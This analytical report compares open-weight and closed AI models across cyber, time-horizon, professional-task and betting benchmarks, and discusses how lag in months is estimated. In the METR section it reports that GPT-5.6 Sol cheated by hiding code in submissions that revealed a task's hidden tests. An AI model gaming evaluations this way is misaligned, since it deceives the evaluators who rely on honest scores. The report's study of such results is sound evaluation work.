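Some users of the Chinese models think the effect is larger. They say that GLM-5.2 works well on security problems but gets worse as its context fills up, and that Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it probably reached AISI's 100-million-token limit while still making progress. They also complain that the limit counts reread text, which makes it much smaller than it sounds.

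The complaint about counting seems right. AISI puts the cost of a full 100-million-token run at about \$85 for Opus 4.6 and \$1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's figure is about one cent per million tokens, which makes sense only if nearly all of them were reread text billed at a low rate. CAISI's budget formula gives reread text little weight, so the roughly 25 million tokens in the earlier example counted as only 769,000. With the same mix, AISI's 100 million tokens would count as about 3 million, three times what CAISI allows for PortBench.

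It's less clear that a larger budget would narrow the gap. On the short tasks, AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before. AISI reports no similar check for The Last Ones. Extra tokens there would help a model that was still advancing when it reached the limit, as Kimi K3 may have been. They would probably do little for GLM-5.2, which had stalled, unless its harness also shortened the history more effectively.

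Every way of setting a budget favours some models. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a cost limit would penalise models with expensive providers and a time limit would penalise slow ones. In ExploitGym, which has a two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. But a turn limit favours models that do a lot of reasoning in each turn, however much that costs.

Lee and Brumley also tested whether the harness was limiting the models' performance. Besides the standard setup, they ran models with coaching and in their developers' command-line products. GPT-5.5 fully exploited one fault when run in its developer's product, but none in the standard setup. No other public model fully exploited any fault in any setup, while Mythos Preview exploited 18 in the standard setup. On this test, the difference between models was far larger than the effect of changing the harness.

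The way AISI accessed the models may also have introduced errors. AISI didn't use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, and outside providers sometimes corrupt tool calls, as Moonshot found with Kimi K2. Such faults would do more harm in a 100-million-token run than in a short task. CAISI checked for them, but AISI doesn't report whether it did.

In contrast, both institutes switched off the US models' filters, which makes closed models look stronger than they are for most customers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to continue on ten ExploitBench tasks, so its users can get all of its measured ability. The scores are a fair comparison of what the models can do, but an attacker without special access to the closed models would find a smaller gap, or none.

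### The cost of each run

The open-weight models were cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One full run on a range (100 million tokens) | One task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about \$85 | \$15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | \$46 | \$6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about \$85 | \$12.50 |
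| DeepSeek V4 Pro | \$1.19 | \$0.28 |

The task costs are comparable only within each pair, because the two pairs solved different sets of tasks. UK AISI and CAISI give no cost for Kimi K3.

If each model were given equal money instead of equal tokens, GLM-5.2 would get almost twice as many tokens as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek could make about 71 full runs for the price of one by Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts don't help a model that stalls at the same step every time, but they can help one that sometimes succeeds. For example, if Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 10%, seven attempts give it about an even chance of at least one completion (1 − 0.9^7 = 52%).

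## Long tasks: METR's time horizon, GDPval-AA and KellyBench

In AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind the closed models on a long simulated attack than on short tasks. Three tests outside cyber also use long tasks, but they define length differently. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. GDPval-AA uses professional work assignments, and KellyBench has an agent place bets throughout a football season.

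### How METR defines a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and gave examples of tasks of different lengths. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

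METR gets these times by paying experienced professionals to attempt the tasks, usually about four people per task, and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times.

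METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time a human needs to complete tasks on which an agent's predicted success rate is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The prediction comes from a logistic curve that METR fits to each agent's results:

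log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means its success falls faster as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that holds for GPT-5, its β is about 0.6, and the rest of its curve looks like this:

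| Time a human expert needs | 27 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's predicted success rate | 80% | 67% | 50% | 38% | 25% |

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average over tasks with very different success rates. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which kind of task they have can therefore do much better than the average suggests.

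The human times are also for people new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A task that takes contractors two hours could take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, so a two-hour horizon may represent much less than two hours of work for a company's own engineers.

### The latest published horizons

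The most recent time horizons are all for closed models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and Tokenfeed, an AI news site, gives the interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
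| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The intervals overlap too much to rank these three models by time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the long ones are more often estimates. The best models now complete most of the suite's tasks, so a few tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

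Cheating is a second problem. METR detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the task's hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. If it discards those runs instead, several of the long tasks have no data, and the upper end of the interval rises to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates for the model a robust measurement.

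METR has since moved away from horizons for the leading models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's public log of horizons ends in May 2026 with Mythos Preview and lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon.

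The log covers open-weight models even less well. The most recent one it includes is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. An earlier METR evaluation found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 had about the same autonomous ability as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of more than half a year. That comparison is too old to show the current gap.

Part of the reason is that METR needs a provider that runs an open-weight model correctly and, to keep METR's tasks private, promises not to keep any data. Moonshot's tests of its vendors showed that some don't meet the first condition.

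Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people affects the horizons themselves more than comparisons between models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the tasks look twice as long as they are would double every model's horizon and leave the ratio between any two of them unchanged. If METR measured the current open-weight models, the ratio between their horizons and those of closed models would therefore be more trustworthy than the horizons themselves.

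### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

METR runs most models in one of two general-purpose harnesses. One is ReAct, the simple loop that CAISI also uses. The other is Triframe. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

Many people suspect that these harnesses understate what the models can do, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into their own coding products. In February 2026, METR (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The developers' products did not give longer horizons:

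| Model | METR's harness | Developer's harness | How often the developer's harness came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The last column comes from a bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates the horizons. Claude Code and ReAct were almost exactly tied. Codex had a shorter horizon than Triframe in most samples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

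With this sample, METR could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either harness. The 14.5% figure corresponds to a difference of about one standard error, and the usual threshold for significance is about two, so Codex would have had to fall short of Triframe by nearly twice as much for the difference to be significant.

The researcher ruled out some other explanations. Opus 4.5 at first had 8 million tokens per run, and its results in Claude Code were still improving near that limit, but raising it to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. The researcher also inspected runs in which the developers' products did much worse than METR's harnesses, and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

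Some of the remaining failures seem to come from using a product built for conversation in a test without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with an offer to do more work "if you want". Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end, identified the result as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In a task that allowed only a few queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers.

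These results are consistent with the larger harness experiments, where Claude models often did well in Claude Code and badly in Codex. METR never ran a model in a rival developer's product, which is where the largest losses appeared. It also normally tries several harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and picks one for each model. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so even METR's own harnesses suit different models. The comparison included no open-weight model, so it doesn't show whether one would gain more from a better harness.

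### GDPval-AA and grading by a model

METR can grade its tasks automatically because each has a clear criterion of success, which most office work lacks. GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of a set of assignments that OpenAI collected from professionals in 44 occupations. An agent might receive a folder of files and have to produce a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness, Stirrup, so the comparison has the usual strengths and weaknesses of that approach.

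Another language model grades the work by comparing two agents' submissions for the same assignment and picking the better one, without knowing which models produced them. Artificial Analysis turns the wins and losses into ratings on the same chess rating scale that CAISI uses.

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. The ratings don't measure whether the work is good enough to use, because a model could win most comparisons with unusable work if its rival's work were worse.

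Random grading errors also narrow the rating gap between models, as faulty tests do on SWE-bench Pro. Suppose model A's work is better than model B's on 75% of assignments, which would put A 190 points ahead if the grader made no mistakes. If the grader picks the wrong submission one time in five, A wins 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of comparisons, and its lead shrinks to about 110 points.

A consistent bias is worse because it can favour either side and does not average out over more assignments. The grader may give higher scores to longer or more polished documents, or to a style that resembles its own. It may also overlook a wrong figure in a convincing spreadsheet. If developers of open-weight models train on output from the same family of models as the grader, their models could score higher because they resemble it. Evaluators can check for this by having professionals grade a sample,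 or by repeating the comparisons with a grader from another developer.

The grading method can change the result a lot even without such a bias. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it uses automatic checks. The maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench patches suggested the same. These findings are a good reason to have a benchmark like GDPval-AA, despite the doubts about its grader.

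Another test of long professional assignments reports scores in per cent. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a set of tax tasks, and these are some of its results:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 22.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 16.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 13.4% |
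| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 6.9% |

GLM-5.3 scores about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol here, but neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Claude Sonnet 5 is its developer's strongest model, so the scores don't show how far GLM-5.3 is from the frontier. Treating open-weight models as a group can be misleading, because GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are 14.5 points apart, many times the gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

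### A football season in KellyBench

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) puts agents through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season and grades them by how much money they have left, so it needs no judge. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, updates its forecasting models and places at least one bet. It can bet on a home win, an away win or a draw, or on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The simulation then settles the bets and gives the agent the new results and player statistics.

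The agent starts with match records going back to 1993 and has to write its own forecasting programs. A full season takes between 500 and 1,000 tool calls. Conditions change as players get injured and teams improve, so a forecasting model that fits the first months may predict poorly later. Grady and colleagues argue that most benchmarks miss this difficulty because their tasks are well specified and their rules stay fixed.

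Good forecasts are only half of the job, since the agent also has to decide how much to stake. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to bet in order to maximise long-run growth:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the probability of winning and r is the profit on each pound staked. If a bet pays £1.10 in profit for every £1 staked and the agent thinks it has a 52% chance of winning, the formula recommends staking 8.4% of the bankroll. But if the true chance is 46%, the agent should not bet at all. An agent that made this mistake once every matchday would typically finish the season with about 45% of its money.

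Every model that Grady and colleagues tested lost money on average over five runs. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average return of −8%. Only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit, and several models went broke in at least one run. Claude Opus 4.6 lost money on average in the standard harness, in Claude Code, and with a library of more than 30 research papers on sports betting. The standard harness already had copies of Claude Code's tools, which may be one reason switching to Claude Code made so little difference.

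General Reasoning, the company behind KellyBench, tested GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model lost about 30% on average over five runs, which would be about £30,000 in a season that starts with £100,000. GPT-5.4 would lose about £8,000. General Reasoning put GLM-5.2 six months or more behind the best closed models.

The returns are a noisy measure of ability because results vary a lot between runs, with some ending in profit and others in ruin. If a model's runs typically differed from their average by 30 percentage points, the 22-point difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would be only slightly larger than its standard error of 19 points. More runs would reduce that error, but they would not remove the luck of the season, because all the agents bet on the same matches and a strategy that suited 2023–24 might have failed a year later.

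The returns also depend on both forecasting skill and how much an agent bets. The bookmakers' margin is about 5.3%, so an agent with no special insight loses about £5 for every £100 it stakes. Over the season, it would lose about £8,000 if it staked £160,000, and about £30,000 if it staked £600,000. An agent that bet a penny on every matchday would have lost almost nothing and beaten every model in the study. GPT-5.4's smaller loss could therefore come entirely from smaller bets.

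Grady and colleagues anticipated this problem and asked experts from betting funds to write a 52-point scale for judging the quality of a strategy. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 26.5%, although GPT-5.4 lost less money. The scale is better evidence than losses of how well the agents understood the job, so a score for GLM-5.2 would be more useful for measuring the gap than its losses are.

### Whether coding benchmarks hide the gap

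One explanation for GLM-5.2's poor season is that developers of open-weight models concentrate on coding benchmarks, which make their models look closer to the frontier than they are on other work. Some of GLM-5.2's other results support this. The Decoder reported that it came close to the leading closed models on long coding tasks but had mixed results on other agentic tests. It almost tied with Claude Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, but fell well behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Tool-Decathlon, another tool-use test.

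But coding does not cleanly separate the benchmarks where open-weight models keep up from those where they fall behind. On PortBench, a coding benchmark that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind GPT-5.5. KellyBench also requires a lot of programming, because the agent has to build its forecasting models in Python. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 led all models on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve a small language model with limited computing power. That long, open-ended machine-learning task is much closer to KellyBench than to fixing a software bug.

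Developers of closed models also train for coding benchmarks. These benchmarks would understate the gap only if open-weight developers gained more from this training, or if their models transferred less of the skill to new kinds of work. The evidence better fits the narrower reading of CAISI's results, that the gap looks smaller on familiar public benchmarks of any kind. KellyBench adds only a little support, because its returns depend heavily on luck and bet size. General Reasoning also runs a platform for environments like KellyBench, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with the usual benchmarks.

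### Does the gap grow with task length?

METR's method comes closest to answering this. Consider two models with horizons of two hours and 30 minutes, and suppose that β is 0.6 for both:

| Time a human expert needs | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 91% | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 50% | 27 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 23% | 27 |
| 16 hours | 14% | 5% | 9 |

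As tasks get longer, the gap in percentage points widens, then narrows as both models come to fail at nearly everything. Yet the stronger model's odds of success are 3.3 times as high at every length, a constant lead of about 210 points on the scale that CAISI uses. A wider gap on longer tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that the weaker model has special trouble with length. It has such trouble only if its β is higher than the stronger model's.

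METR's original method gives each model its own β. Nguyen and Fithian compared it with a version in which all 26 models share one β, and the shared version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Success therefore seems to fall at a similar rate for most of the models as tasks get longer, although the shared version may also predict better because there are too few long tasks to estimate each model's β well. METR's log has no open-weight models from 2026, so the newest ones could still be an exception.

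Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much less progress than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If the range from two to 30 minutes lies between the horizons of an open-weight and a closed model, the ratio of those horizons will exaggerate the gap between the models.

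The other two tests can't settle the question, because GDPval-AA combines short and long assignments in a single rating and KellyBench has only one length, a full season. Other results outside cyber are mixed. GLM-5.2 did well on PostTrainBench, and the cheap DeepSeek V4 Flash was statistically level with GPT-5.5 on Wan and colleagues' 20-subtask chains. Both results suggest that the gap doesn't always widen on long jobs. Artificial Analysis could learn more from its existing data by calculating separate ratings for assignments that take professionals an hour and those that take a week.

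## Stating the gap in months: why estimates run from three to ten

General Reasoning used KellyBench to put GLM-5.2 at least six months behind the best closed models. Other tests of the same model give lags from just over three months to almost seven, and estimates for open-weight models in general run as high as ten. The estimates vary partly because the tests differ, and partly because two people can calculate very different lags from the same scores.

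### Calculating the lag

The basic calculation has three steps:

1. Take the open-weight model's score on a test or index.
2. Find the first date on which a publicly available closed model reached that score.
3. Subtract that date from the day the open-weight model came out or, for the current lag, from today's date.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, 2026. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, which Raschka dates to November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag also depends on which release date is used. It was only 53 days at Moonshot's launch on October 24, before anyone could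 download the weights.

On December 3 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so the score gap between it and Kimi was 31 points. A better closed model widens the score gap as soon as it comes out but doesn't change the lag, because closed models still first reached Kimi's score of 337 on September 1. The lag therefore measures how much later Kimi reached 337 than closed models did, not how long open-weight models will take to reach 368.

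Raschka found that other well-known open-weight models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind when their weights came out. Ergo, the best American open-weight model on this index, is about three months further behind than Kimi.

Closed models improve in steps, so people can count the lag in two ways. Suppose closed models score 70 in January and 80 in April, and an open-weight model scores 72 in July. Closed models first reached 72 in April, so the lag is three months. But the open-weight model has also just overtaken the January model, six months after its release. Both figures are correct, and people use both to describe "the gap".

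### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

A single benchmark is little use for tracking the lag over several years because, as Epoch AI points out, models soon saturate it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by linking many benchmarks through the models they have in common. If a model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores help show how much harder the new one is. Models tested on only one of them can then be placed on the same scale.

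*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which is similar to the item response theory that CAISI uses. The main difference is that Epoch works with whole benchmark scores instead of individual tasks, and it gives each benchmark its own slope:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The next table shows what an eight-point difference would mean on two invented benchmarks, both with α = 0.1.

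| Benchmark | Model at 150 | Model at 158 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, difficulty 130 | 88% | 94% | 6 |
| Newer, difficulty 160 | 27% | 45% | 18 |

When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's METR time horizon. If that still holds, a model eight points ahead can manage tasks about three times as long (2^(8/5) ≈ 3).

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index score. The method needs benchmark scores between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out tests that produce chess-style ratings, such as those that compare two agents' work. Some benchmark scores come from developers' own reports, which may be selective. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent rankings. It also warns that open-weight developers may optimise harder for benchmarks, in which case the index understates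 the gap.

### Epoch's estimates from October 2025 and May 2026

Epoch has used the index for two estimates of the overall open-weight lag:

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | January 2023 to October 2025 | January 1 to May 28, 2026 |
| Average lag | 3.5 months, reported as "3 months" in the headline | 4 months |
| 90% interval for the lag | 1.1 to 5.3 months | Not given |
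| Average score gap | 7 points | 8 points |
| 90% interval for the score gap | 0 to 14 points | 7 to 11 points |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly, but the evidence for this is thin. The four-month figure falls well within the earlier interval, and Epoch also changed its method, from averaging the lag over capability levels in October to averaging it over days in May. The lag also varied widely around the earlier average. Epoch AI found that Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini.

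Both estimates favor open-weight models when scores are close. In May, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of bootstrap samples. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Comparing those scores alone gives a lag of at least five months. But both scores are uncertain by several points, and if Kimi beat Gemini in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI's rule would count it as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

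The score gap has no such allowance. Epoch compares the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That is more than twice the four-month lag, so the lag and the score gap are not equivalent.

Epoch AI has also found that, since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a separate measure. Meta's Llama models shortened it in the earlier years, but they are American and so don't shorten the Chinese lag.

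The only two newer estimates Epoch AI lists are for particular skills. One is the lag of six to seven months on cyber tests. The other is a lag of about seven months for open-weight models on a September 2026 test of visual and spatial reasoning using photos of partly built IKEA furniture.

### Artificial Analysis's two indices

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of selected tests, and a Progress Index, which Raschka used. The Intelligence Index now gives much more weight to agentic tests. The category then called "Agents" made up 25% of version 4.0 in January 2026 and 34% of version 4.1 in June. In the current version, 5.0.1, tests of agents working with tools make up about 60% of the weight, based on Artificial Analysis's published list. That total includes command-line tasks in the coding and science categories, so it isn't directly comparable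 with the earlier figures. The rest covers areas such as factual knowledge, physics problems and reading long documents.

These changes keep the index relevant to how people use models, but they make old and new scores incomparable. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April and the best closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60. In June, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model on the index so far but scored only 51, because the harder version 4.1 had lowered scores.

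The Progress Index avoids this problem by using item response theory to combine results from different tests, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains. Neither the Progress Index nor the ECI has a fixed agentic share, because the statistical fit determines how much each test contributes. A lag on either index therefore mixes question sets and agentic work in proportions that are hard to see.

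### Five lags for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is a useful test case because many evaluators have measured it. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculated its lag on the Intelligence Index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* CAISI (2026) and AISI compared it with specific closed models. The table gives the lag from each closed model's release to June 16, 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The last column gives Epoch's rating of each closed model.

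| Test | Closed model at the same level | Its release date | Lag | Its ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 3.4 months | 156.1 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 4.3 months | 155.3 |
| CAISI's overall scale | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 6.1 months | 153.7 |
| AISI's cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 6.7 months | 149.9 |
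| KellyBench | – | – | 6 months or more | – |

The longest exact lag is twice the shortest, but all four closed models came out within fifteen weeks of each other. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are only 2.4 points apart on the ECI, and their 90% intervals mostly overlap. A small change in GLM-5.2's measured ability could therefore move its lag from three months to six.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the Intelligence Index and CAISI's scale. Version 4.1 of the index included two public tests, GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, while CAISI's scale included PortBench, the private software test on which GLM-5.2 did badly. AISI's two results are from the same field, so the length of the attack is the most obvious difference between them, although AISI considers the cyber range weaker evidence than the short tasks. The KellyBench figure is the least exact because an agent's losses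 over a season depend on luck and how much it bets.

The differences can be larger for other models. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro span nearly six months. It was 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, where yaroslavvb matched it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks, and CAISI estimated eight months overall.

None of these lags measures how far ahead the best closed model was at the time. Claude Fable 5 came out a week before GLM-5.2 and scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, compared with GLM-5.2's 51. Its release widened the score gap but didn't add to GLM-5.2's lag.

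### Public and private benchmarks

The highest estimates come from private benchmarks. In a 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

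The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5%. For each threshold, they measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. When the same two models were the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted the pair only once.

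No benchmark had scores for every important model, so the researchers also judged whether each crossing was really the first. They rejected a result if an untested model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments. The researchers overruled some of them, always to accept a result that Claude had rejected. About 110 results remained.

This method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's. Suppose the best open-weight score on a benchmark jumps from 30% to 50%, and different closed models had crossed 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% ten, eight, six and four months earlier. Raschka's method counts only the final score, so the lag is four months. Averaging the lags at all four thresholds gives seven months. This can explain why even the public figure is higher than most estimates from indices, but it doesn't explain the difference between the public and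 private figures, because it affects both kinds of benchmark alike.

The researchers warn that faulty providers might explain part of that difference, because several evaluators run their private tests through outside providers. Some of these tests were also less private for closed developers. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and closed models had been run on the ARC-AGI puzzles through their developers' own services. Either could have raised closed models' scores and made the lag look longer than it was.

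The tests also differ in subject, and all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so if open-weight models were unusually weak at abstract reasoning, that would look like a weakness on private tests. The finding still fits what CAISI and Amazon saw on their private software tasks, which included no reasoning puzzles. The lag is probably longer on private tests, but this evidence doesn't establish that it is twice as long.

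### Optimisation for public tests

The simplest explanation for the longer lag on private benchmarks is that open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Epoch AI considers this plausible. Nathan Lambert, who used to work on the fully open OLMo models, gives a reason for it in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026).

Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed American developers do, because they want their models to be seen as close behind the best.

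Lambert also warns against taking this too far. Open-weight models are far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on many others that nobody is likely to have trained for. In everyday use they seem less robust, for example on very long contexts, but they don't seem to be a fundamentally different class of model. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly called Kimi K3 a very good model that probably does better on benchmarks than in practice.

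### Training environments

A training environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic grader, where a model practises using tools and learns from its successes. Lambert reports that the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new environments, and that trailing companies, many of them Chinese, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on any test in the Intelligence Index that an environment can mirror.

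This would produce a short lag on coding and command-line work, where environments have been on sale for a while, and a longer lag in newer fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is more often private. Lambert gives no prices or sales figures and admits that evidence on the newer fields is very limited. But GLM-5.3's large gain on Terminal-Bench, which came entirely from post-training, shows how quickly a developer can catch up on command-line tasks.

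### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer use a rival's expensive model to improve its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output. MiniMax may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens this way. By comparison, about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models.

The benefits of distillation depend heavily on the size of the model being trained and on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. After training on R1's output, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%. Distillation cut the computing power needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and a hundredfold or more on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold reduction across a wide range of abilities.

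Lambert thinks people overstate the importance of distillation, because agentic skill depends more on practice in training environments. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he argued in Interconnects that distillation had contributed at most a relatively small part of the model's ability. Mowshowitz described it as "somewhat distilled". Neither had access to Moonshot's training data, so how much the company relied on Claude remains unknown.

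### Computing power

Open-weight developers have far fewer chips than closed ones, which limits the size of their models and, more importantly, the number of experiments they can run to find better methods. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. If distillation reduces the computing that open-weight developers need by a factor of five, a tenfold disadvantage still leaves them at a twofold disadvantage.

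Copying a rival's methods also helps. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with much less computing power. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and closed developers would keep improving in the meantime. A delay like this would produce a fairly steady lag of a few months, which is roughly what the indices show.

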